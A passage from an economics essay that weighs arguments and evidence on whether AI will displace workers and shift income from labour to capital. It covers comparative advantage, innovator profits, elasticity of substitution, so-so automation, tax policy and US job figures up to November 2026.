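The person has a comparative advantage in letters in every row. But if a person needs at least $15 an hour to live, the wage is high enough only in the first and last rows. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't determine the wage. With a legal minimum wage of $10, nobody would hire the person in the three middle rows, so the theory is compatible with mass unemployment.

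Smith's hope rests on the last row. The more a server can do, the more people will pay to use one, and high rents make it wasteful to use servers for letters. There is good evidence so far that computing is scarce. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia's chips from four or five years earlier were rising in price. In September he told the journalist Ezra Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

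Returns like that encourage people to build more data centres. Huang expects supply to overtake demand eventually, though not in the next two or three years. Rents would then fall towards the cost of building and running the servers, and the highest possible wage would fall with them. Pascual Restrepo reached a similar long-run result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

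Another reply is that people whom AI has priced out could still work for each other, as they did before AI, and so need not be poorer than they are today. This is a good argument as long as they can still afford land, energy and materials, which data centres also need. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about three million by 1960. A horse could pull a cart as well as ever, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and can vote.

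### Do buyers get the gains?

Defenders of markets also argue that competition gives most of the benefit of new technology to customers, which would contradict Hinton's forecast that a few people will be rich and most will be poorer.

Suppose a firm answers complaints for other companies at $10 a letter, and AI reduces its cost per letter from $10 to $2. It can keep charging $10 and make $8 on each letter until rivals with the same AI charge $9, then $7. With enough rivals, the price ends up close to $2 and the customers get almost all of the $8 saving. This might not happen if one firm had a patent, data that nobody else had, or customers who would find it hard to leave.

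In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, estimated how much of the value of innovations goes to the innovators. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation above the ordinary return on its capital. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the value they created, profits should have risen strongly with productivity, but the connection was weak. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. By his estimate, they kept 2.2% of the total value over the life of an innovation.

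A simplified calculation shows why the figure is so small. If an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 15 years the innovator has kept about $34 of the $1,500 saved, or a little over 2%.

If this applied to AI, its developers would keep only 2.2% of the benefit. If AI were worth $5 trillion a year, their share would be $110 billion, so a few companies could have a huge rise in profits while their customers got nearly all of the benefit.

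Most of the other 98% in Nordhaus's figure goes to buyers, who may be companies that buy AI rather than workers. A clerk who loses a $60,000 job gets slightly cheaper goods like everyone else, but these do little to make up for the lost salary. The 2% also leaves out the ordinary return on capital. If a trillion dollars' worth of data centres earned an ordinary 8%, their owners would receive $80 billion a year, none of which would count as Schumpeterian profit.

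Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over half a century and a whole economy, and AI may be unusual. Data-centre owners who can recover their building costs in little more than a year, before running costs, are keeping far more than 7%, at least for now. Huang also said in May that the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic had become excellent. AI developers may find it harder to keep their prices up, however. According to Wallstreetcn, Huang said that the market share of open models, which competitors can download and run, had risen from 20% to 70%. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI developers will keep most of the gains for long, but it is much weaker evidence about the owners of computing and almost no evidence about the people who lose their jobs.

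### Huang against Hinton

The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2026. In June, Afifi-Sabet (2026) used one of Huang's remarks as a headline, *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense*. A month later, Huang told Axios (2026) that it was also "complete nonsense" that AI would destroy half of American jobs. The July claim is much easier to defend, because it would still be true if AI eliminated one job in ten, a loss that would make the June remark badly wrong.

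Huang has a commercial interest in AI. Nvidia supplies OpenAI and Anthropic and has invested in both, and in data-centre companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. It would sell fewer chips if workers, companies or politicians turned against AI, and Huang told Axios that frightening people away from AI was the greater danger. He was Nvidia's chief executive when he made these remarks. Stanciuc reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026) that he resigned on 12 November, and Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026) that the board reinstated him on the 23rd.

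None of this makes his argument wrong. His distinction between a job's purpose and its tasks is sound, and Gans and Goldfarb, who aren't in the chip business, reach a similar conclusion more carefully. He is less convincing about ambition, which he thinks economists leave out of their models. Ambition creates jobs only when someone can pay for the work, so a library with plenty of ideas but no budget can't hire anyone.

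His evidence is weaker still. He told the Milken audience that investors had put $100 billion into start-ups the year before, and that it "all went to jobs". But minutes earlier he had said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to get more computing capacity. AI companies spend a good part of the money they raise on computing, and much of that spending benefits Nvidia.

In September Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Constantin quoted Huang as answering, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Huang's own remarks in May show that this was an exaggeration. He said then that a famous computer scientist, clearly Hinton, was "absolutely right" that AI would become better than people at studying scans, though wrong that this would wipe out radiologists' jobs. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that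 Huang also complained that talk of doom could put young people off college by making them fear for their job prospects. Scribner added that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" in August.

In an interview the Guardian published on 13 October, Hinton replied that he was pointing out a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He was defending his warning about an AI takeover. The same defence does not work for his forecast about jobs, because he had introduced it as "what's actually going to happen".

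Hinton could have made the weaker claim about jobs too. A government might sensibly prepare for mass unemployment even if it thought the chance was only 10%. Huang could still object that warnings can do harm, for example by discouraging a student from taking a degree that would have led to a good job.

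## The case that the technology itself would shift income to capital

Huang and Hinton disagree about whether jobs will disappear, but neither blames the technology itself. Some economists argue that if machines can replace people in nearly every task, people will contribute a shrinking share of what an economy produces, whether the machines belong to shareholders, a government or the workers themselves. The economic system determines who receives the machines' output, but it can't make human work as important to production as it was. If this argument is right, Hinton's claim that the outcome is "not AI's fault" is at best partly true.

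### How easily capital replaces labour

The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily capital can take the place of labour in production. It is low for hammers, because a carpenter with ten hammers still has only two hands, and high for a machine that runs without anyone. Economists often express it with this formula for an economy's output:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ), so it equals 2 when ρ is 0.5.

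Let a = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and L = 1. With K = 1, output is also 1. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what a little more labour would add to output. Here that is 0.6, so the labour share is 60%. Now let K rise to 16, which has a square root of 4:

Y = (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1)² = 2.2² = 4.84

Labour supplies 0.6 of the 2.2 in the brackets, so its share falls to 27%. But the wage more than doubles, to 1.32, which is 27% of 4.84.

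The next table shows the effect of the same increase in capital at other elasticities. Before the increase, workers received 0.60 and capital owners 0.40 in every case.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 96% | 1.54 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 60% | 1.82 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 4.84 | 27% | 1.32 | 3.52 |
| Infinite | 7.00 | 9% | 0.60 | 6.40 |

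More capital lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. The wage doesn't fall in any row, even the last, where capital can do anything a worker can.

Hinton's forecast therefore contains two claims: that a few people will become much richer and that most will become poorer. A falling labour share would support the first claim but not the second. At an elasticity of 2, the owners' income grows almost ninefold, but the real wage also rises, to 2.2 times its earlier level.

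### A forecast of extreme inequality

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel caused a lively argument about this at the end of 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). The paper starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

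Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They compare capital owners with people who own all the wells in a desert. If every owner digs more wells, the price of water can fall so far that together they earn less. This happens in the first row of the table, where the owners have 16 times as much capital but their income drops from 0.40 to 0.06. The evidence mostly supports Trammell and Patel here. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Rognlie (2016) had already objected that accounts like Piketty's needed "empirically improbable" elasticities.

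They expect AI and robots to change this. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, extra capital stays useful without extra workers, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel measure the effect on inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel think shares in companies will earn much higher returns than ordinary houses, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably above 0.9. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to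 import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

Trammell and Patel doubt that a society could avoid all this by developing only the kinds of AI that help workers. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of the proceeds, wages must grow without limit. Sooner or later a worker will cost more than the machine that could replace them, however expensive that machine is. This is the strongest argument for blaming the technology, and it applies to a public hospital with a fixed budget as well as to a company. But it shows only that replacing people will become tempting. A government could still forbid it, though the cost of doing so would grow every year.

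Trammell and Patel's essay gives less support to Hinton's claim that most people will be poorer. In a note added in January 2026, they wrote that under full automation "absolute wages may even be very high".

### Would the labour share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labour, but he thinks Trammell and Patel moved too quickly from a rising capital share to a capital share of 100%. People invest only while the return covers both the wear on their machines and their impatience to spend the money. If returns fall below that level, they stop adding capital, and the labour share settles above zero.

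In the example with an elasticity of 2, one more unit of capital adds 0.40 to output at the start and 0.22 when K is 16, and it never adds less than 0.16. These would be unrealistically high as yearly returns, but the logic is the same at lower ones. If investors need 10% a year, they keep adding capital for ever and the labour share falls towards zero. If they need 33%, they stop when K is about 2, with the labour share still just over half.

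Albrecht's own example uses 33%, with 30% for depreciation and 3% for impatience. He argues that rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, so the same advances that let AI replace workers also make AI hardware a worse investment. The rise in the price of older Nvidia chips, which Huang mentioned in May 2026, counts against this objection. In an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas that June, Patel gave the example of the H100, which cost more to rent than it had three years earlier.

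Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave a different reason for doubt in the same interview. People sometimes want a human to provide a service, and humans stay scarce however many machines there are. He and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the person's print fell sharply, while bids for the AI's stayed the same. Imas thinks the buyers valued a connection with the artist, and that patients might similarly pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if AI did everything else.

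Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict a rich future. The Mongolian might expect people to have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people spent it on new things that machines could make, and singers still receive a negligible share. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he said it "could go either way". Evidence from one art print can't show how much of their income people would spend on each other's work, and Imas himself complained that economists lack the data.

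### What would make wages fall

In the table, labour was always worth at least as much as before because capital became more plentiful and the tasks people did stayed the same. AI may also take over some of those tasks.

Raising a, the weight of capital, is a crude way to put this into the formula. If a goes from 0.4 to 0.9 while K stays at 16, output rises from 4.84 to 13.69 but the wage falls from 1.32 to 0.37. That is less than the wage of 0.6 that workers earned when K was 1. Adding more capital then raises the wage again and brings it back to 0.6 when K reaches 43.

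*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all human work. In the paper's model, tasks differ in complexity, and technology gradually automates the more complex ones. If this happens slowly enough, people always have enough work, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity people can handle, machines eventually exceed it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before that point if automation proceeds faster than new capital is supplied, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks.

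Scarce land or energy can make things worse. Anton Korinek points out in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the bottleneck for most of history, and that the Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck instead. To see how land matters, imagine a country where landowners receive 20% of all income and where 15 robots, each as good as a person, join every worker. With 16 times as many hands on the same land, output rises about ninefold, but each pair of hands adds less to it. The wage changes by a factor of

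16^(−0.2) = 0.57

so workers lose 43% of their pay in the middle of an enormous boom. If landowners received only 5%, the loss would be 13%. Trammell and Patel put the current share of natural resources in world income at about 5%. They expect it to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

### Estimates for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different kinds of AI progress would do to the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic's Peter McCrory co-wrote it. It presents three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. In the mildest, AI hardly affects pay or unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work (the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office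 staff) by 2030.

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Compared with an economy without AI |
|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | +32% |
| Average wage | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +81% |

In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment reaches 11.9% and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. The labour share falls even though they assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5. This is because when AI takes over a task, everything the employer used to pay a worker for it goes to capital, even if the employer saves very little. So even if critics showed that Trammell and Patel's elasticity is too high, the labour share could still fall.

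Most workers in the model could be worse off even as the average wage rises by nearly a tenth. Cognitive occupations account for about 60% of workers, and most of these people end up either unemployed or paid less than they would have been without AI. This result is quite close to Hinton's forecast, but only the most extreme of the three scenarios produces it.

Whether even the average rises depends on how fast the economy can add capital. Workers and capital owners divide the gain in productivity between them, roughly according to

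0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital = gain in productivity

In the middle scenario, the gain is about 3.2%. Wages rise by 5.4% if the price of capital stays the same, but they must fall if that price rises by more than 8%, because the owners of capital then take more than the whole gain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI if investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return, but 9.2% lower if a 1% rise in the price of capital increases its supply by only 1%.

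The worst AI for workers may therefore be mediocre AI, which takes over many tasks but saves little on each. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which output rises by 7.2%, but protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. When Patel raised a similar possibility, Trammell thought it would require rather special conditions, since AI good enough to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas worried more about a slow decline. Machines replaced American telephone operators over about 20 years without it ever looking like an emergency, and many of the operators found other work at lower pay.

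Other papers from 2026 give a better outlook for wages than for labour's share of income. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), further automation would raise average wages while lowering labour's share, though it could reduce pay in some sectors. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that AI raises wages unless it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates mostly come from machines that couldn't write a letter or read a contract, so they may understate how easily AI can replace labour.

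### When AI can do everything

In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker. He also asks which work people would still do, separating bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quoted his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing would be more useful elsewhere.

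Output in his model eventually becomes the sum of what computing and people contribute. If people contribute 1 and computing contributes 9, the labour share is 10%. If computing's contribution grows to 999, the labour share falls to 0.1%, although people earn the same as before.

*Full* automation may not eliminate labour income either. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but their total income need not do the same if better tools or more capital raise the value of the remaining tasks fast enough.

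### A reply on Hinton's behalf

Hinton could accept all of this and still blame the capitalist system. A fall in the market value of labour makes people poor only if they depend on selling it. A pensioner who lives off her shares, for example, doesn't become poorer because AI can do her old job.

In the earlier example, the wage fell from 0.6 to 0.37 when AI took over most tasks. If a separate group owns the machines, workers are about 40% poorer than at the start. If the workers own the machines equally, each has an income of 13.69, compared with 1 at the start. The technology and the labour share, about 3%, are the same in both cases.

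Most Americans are much closer to the first case. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that the poorest half hold 1% of publicly traded shares. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario for 2030, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully protect the incomes of cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

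This is a good defence of Hinton's view of poverty, but AI would still be part of the cause. Unequal ownership does much less harm while people can earn a living, so the poverty he predicts would require both the technology and unequal ownership. Capitalism wouldn't have to produce that poverty, since a market economy in which everyone owned plenty of shares would avoid it.

The reply also assumes that people could still change who owns what. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues that people with neither capital nor useful labour would have no leverage, so they would have to rely on charity, even if it came from a government. Office workers who want a share of the gains can threaten to strike today, but the threat gives them very little leverage once their employer can manage without them.

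## The case that laws and bargaining power decide who gains

Employees can insist on a share of the gains from a new machine if their employer can't run it without them. Karl Marx and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson built their accounts of technology around this bargaining power. Their views come closest to Hinton's remark that the fault lies with the capitalist system, but they disagree with each other about what is wrong with that system and whether laws can fix it.

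### Marx on machinery

Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that machinery "as such, is not responsible" for depriving workers of their living. A power loom makes the same amount of cloth in less time, so a society that installs one has at least as much to share and could shorten everyone's working day.

In Marx's account, a worker spends part of the day producing the value of his own wage and the rest producing for the owner, and factory owners bought looms to lengthen the second part. Suppose each part lasts six hours. If machines halve the cost of everything the worker buys, three hours' work covers the same standard of living, and the owner gets nine hours instead of six. This arithmetic relies on the labour theory of value, which traces the value of goods to the labour needed to make them. Most economists now reject that theory, but the distinction between a machine and its use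 doesn't depend on it.

Economists of the time replied that a firm that saves on wages frees enough money to employ the same workers elsewhere. Marx answered with the example of a carpet factory that pays 100 men £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on machines, so he has nothing left to hire anyone with. If the machines cost only £1,000, the other £500 would employ 16 men at most. The dismissed men also stop buying food and clothes, which puts other people out of work. Marx accepted that machinery could create jobs in other industries, since a mill that weaves four times as much cloth needs four times as much yarn, but he denied that there had to be enough of these jobs or that the dismissed men would get them.

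The standard objection is that industrial workers later did well. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

This is a serious problem for Marx's view that capitalism turns machines against workers. Elsewhere in the book he allows that workers might buy more while receiving a smaller share of what they produce, but after 1840 their wages grew faster than output. Yet the same figures support his distinction. British owners kept adding machines in both periods, and workers did badly in the first and well in the second, so mechanisation alone can't explain what happened to wages.

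### Capitalism can go either way

Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology over the past thousand years. In it, they argue that British workers eventually did better partly because railways and new industries gave them new kinds of work, and partly because they won the vote and the right to form unions.

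They reject the assumption that higher productivity always raises wages, which they call the productivity bandwagon. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, which can be very different from average output per worker. Suppose ten packers in a warehouse each pack 100 parcels a day. The owner could buy robots that pack 900 parcels and keep one packer for the other 100. Output per worker would rise tenfold, but an extra packer would add no more than before. Or the owner could buy scanners that let each packer pack 150 parcels. If customers want the extra parcels, another packer would be worth 50% more to the owner, who would then have a reason to hire. The packers may still need a union, or rival warehouses looking for staff, to get a share of the extra money.

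The owner's choice depends on taxes, on what technology companies sell and on how much trouble the packers can cause. Workers can therefore gain or lose under capitalism. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated that automation reduced the demand for American labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%.

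The United States was capitalist throughout, so "the capitalist system" can't be the whole explanation. But these estimates don't show why the balance changed. Weaker unions and lower taxes on equipment may have encouraged firms to automate, or computers may have been better at replacing clerks than at giving them new things to do. In the second case, laws could have had much less effect on the outcome.

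Marx blamed private ownership of the machines, while Acemoglu and Johnson blame the way owners and developers use their power, which laws and unions can limit. Hinton's sentence in the Financial Times sounds like Marx, but he has praised capitalism and asked for it to be well regulated, so his view is much closer to Acemoglu and Johnson's.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo think that brilliant machines threaten workers less than mediocre ones do. They use the term **so-so automation** for machines that are just good enough to replace people but hardly raise productivity. Suppose 20 clerks each earn $50,000 a year and together answer 100,000 letters, at a cost of $10 a letter. The table compares two AI systems that could replace them.

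| AI's cost per letter | Clerks replaced | Saving per year | Jobs the saving could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | 20 | $50,000 | 1 |
| $2.00 | 20 | $800,000 | 16 |

All the clerks lose their jobs in both cases, but the better AI leaves the firm or its customers far more to spend on other things. The comparison is rough, because people won't spend the whole saving on human work, and the AI's supplier employs people too. Marx's first carpet factory is the extreme case, since its machines cost exactly as much as the men they replaced.

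A common example is the self-checkout till, where shoppers do the scanning themselves. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that this leaves out the productive work cashiers can do once they are free of the till. Cashiers can do other work, but somebody has to pay them for it, and a machine that saves little money doesn't free up much for their wages.

A firm may even gain from a machine that makes the economy less productive. Suppose a packer's union has won her $40 an hour, and her work would be worth $30 an hour anywhere else. A machine that does her job for $35 saves her employer $5 an hour but costs her $10. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites evidence from Acemoglu's own work with Restrepo that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere.

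Marx gave a similar example. The engineer James Nasmyth told a royal commission that he had brought in self-acting machine tools because of the long strikes of 1851. He cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

### How the United States taxes workers and machines

Taxes can also make workers look more expensive than they are. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated effective American tax rates, which account for allowances and deductions.

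| What the government taxes | Effective rate |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5% to 33.5% |
| Equipment and software, 2000 | About 20% |
| Equipment and software, 2010s | About 10% |
| Equipment and software, after the 2017 tax law | About 5% |

Suppose a clerk would do a day's work for $140 after tax. At a tax rate of 30%, her employer has to pay $200. A machine that costs $180 a day is cheaper for the employer, even though it uses up more than the $140 the clerk would accept.

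Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4% and the labour share by 0.8 of a percentage point. They proposed adding a tax of about 10% on automation if Congress left existing rates alone. Firms would then replace workers only where machines cut costs by more than that, and employment would rise by 1.1%.

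The size of these effects is very uncertain. An earlier draft, which Brookings summarised in *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), put the best tax on labour at 9%, half the published figure, and the gain in employment at 6.5%. In a comment printed with the final version, the economist Eric Zwick objected to the assumption that investors respond to taxes about as weakly as workers do. He cited estimates that investors are roughly 10 to 20 times as responsive. If so, a high tax on capital would do much more harm. He also cited studies of tax breaks for equipment that found employment unchanged or higher. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, argued in reply to a related MIT report that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

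A second commentator, Lawrence Katz, doubted that officials could tell which investments deserve the automation tax. Driverless lorries, for example, might seem to replace drivers for little gain, but they might make transport cheap enough for firms to sell fresh food across the country, which would create new jobs.

Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. A July 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the year of purchase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the law cut the effective tax rate on a corporation's new equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Acemoglu's because the methods differ.

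The change matters less than those figures suggest, because companies get the same deduction, only sooner. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that deducts a $100,000 server at once saves $21,000 in tax. If it spreads the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $4,200 a year, which is worth about $19,100 today at 5% interest, so deducting at once gains it about 2% of the server's price. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the law would raise investment by only 1.4%. Companies can also immediately deduct what they spend on training, so most of the remaining bias comes from taxes on wages.

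### AI that makes workers more valuable

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to do more than correct the tax system. They define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives instructions so detailed that untrained people could follow them, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets novices compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any existing workers to displace. The three economists consider only technology that creates new tasks, like the third tool, unambiguously pro-worker.

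They also cite a real case from 2024, when a Chinese delivery company gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that turns their text into speech and customers' speech into text. Customers had rated these couriers below their colleagues because the couriers couldn't easily phone from the door. With the chatbot, they caught up on ratings and outperformed couriers who could hear.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think markets supply too little AI of this kind. Developers build what their customers already buy, some managers want to depend less on their staff, and many AI researchers see the highest goal as a machine that surpasses people at everything. Hinton, by contrast, told Fortune that researchers work on whatever problems make them curious and don't start from a common goal for humanity.

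Besides tax reform, the paper's nine proposals include stricter competition policy, more say for workers, and legal protection for people whose work companies use to train AI. Looser licensing rules would let a nurse with an AI do some of a doctor's work. The plan would start with health care and education, where the government pays much of the bill and can decide what to buy. A good precedent is a 2009 law that paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalized those that didn't. After it passed, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade.

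But getting hospitals to adopt a technology is easier than controlling what it does to their staff. Gans, whose O-ring model supports the idea that people benefit from partial automation, complained that the paper left him unsure what pro-worker AI is. One of its examples supports his complaint. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a search tool for patent examiners pro-worker only tentatively, because it might let examiners make deeper comparisons or might let fewer of them do the same work. An official deciding whether to pay for the tool couldn't tell from the software which would happen. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objected more broadly that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions, which Washington can't plan.

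The proposal also assumes that AI will remain better at assisting experts than at replacing them. AI can be a useful assistant even if it is sometimes wrong, but it has to be right almost every time to work alone. Acemoglu and his co-authors mention an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations in 2025. But as AI makes fewer mistakes, employers have less need for people to catch them. The three economists think AI that surpasses people at everything is a long way off. If they are wrong, such AI could do both the new tasks and the old ones.

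### How much room is there to choose?

Governments have banned machines before. Marx wrote that the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, caused riots in seventeenth-century Europe. Leiden's town council banned it, Hamburg's senate had it burnt in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 prohibited it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. But the Dutch had permitted it, under conditions, since 1661, so the German ban delayed the loom for decades but did not stop it.

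Unions have had some success in limiting how employers use AI. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won an agreement that studios can't require them to use it. They had bargaining power because studios need experienced screenwriters, and nearly all of these belong to the same union. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to any union, and a call centre can replace its staff much more easily than a studio can replace its screenwriters.

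Competition between firms leaves some room for choice, but less when the AI is better. In the letter-writing example, a firm that keeps its clerks has costs only 5% higher than a rival that uses the mediocre AI, and a modest change in taxes could make up the difference. If the rival uses the better AI, the firm's costs are five times as high as the rival's, and none of the tax changes that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo considered would come close to saving the clerks' jobs. Laws can therefore prevent so-so automation through modest tax changes, but Hinton expects AI that is much better than so-so, such as the chatbot his niece uses.

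Foreign competition is another constraint. Katz cited French research that found automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally, but not in others. A country that discouraged automation in its car factories might lose the jobs to foreign carmakers instead. It would have more freedom to discourage it in schools, hospitals and restaurants, whose customers can't easily go abroad.

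### Hinton's remedy

Hinton wants rules that let companies profit only by doing good. For jobs, tax reform comes closest to such a rule. Acemoglu told Brookings that the beauty of this kind of reform is "leaving automation decisions in the private sector" while removing artificial incentives to automate.

But it would be a small remedy for the problem Hinton describes. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so a 4% rise in employment would add about 6.4 million, less than half of Goldman Sachs's estimate of 15 million displaced workers. The 4% also comes from a model of the economy before ChatGPT, so the effect might be quite different now.

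Hinton treats companies' influence over politicians as an obstacle to regulation. Acemoglu and Johnson think unequal power is the main problem, so they want both better rules and more say for workers. Office workers who want more say would do better to demand it now, while their employers still need them.

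## Has AI raised unemployment so far?

Unemployment in the United States is lower than it was when Hinton spoke to the Financial Times. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Employment and the Unemployment Rate Rose in November* (2025) reports that the rate was 4.4% in September 2025 and 4.6% that November. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 4.0% by November 2026. These rates are far from mass unemployment. But some people could have lost their jobs to AI even as the overall rate fell, and the fall is less encouraging than it looks.

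### The job market since September 2025

| United States | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Change in payroll jobs that month | +108,000 | −6,000 |
| Participation rate | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Share of the population with a job | 59.7% | 59.3% |

The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. A drop in this rate explains how unemployment could fall while a smaller share of people had jobs. In November 2026, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.1 million to 6.9 million, but the labour force also shrank by 178,000, so the unemployment rate fell mainly because people stopped looking for work.

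If labor force participation had stayed at 62.4% and all the extra people were unemployed, the unemployment rate would now be about 5%. This is the most pessimistic reading, because some of those people have retired. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), participation has changed little since January, when the Bureau makes its yearly update to its population estimates, so part of the drop may come from that update.

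Job growth has been slow, averaging 71,000 a month in 2026 and 47,000 over the last three months. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 that month, not a loss. There are good explanations that don't involve AI. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration close to zero, 47,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep unemployment from rising. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation.

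A single month's payroll figure is also unreliable. The Bureau can be confident that employment changed only when the figure is a gain or loss of at least about 122,000 jobs. On the day Hinton's interview appeared, it announced that employers had added 22,000 jobs in August 2025. By December it had revised this to a loss of 26,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

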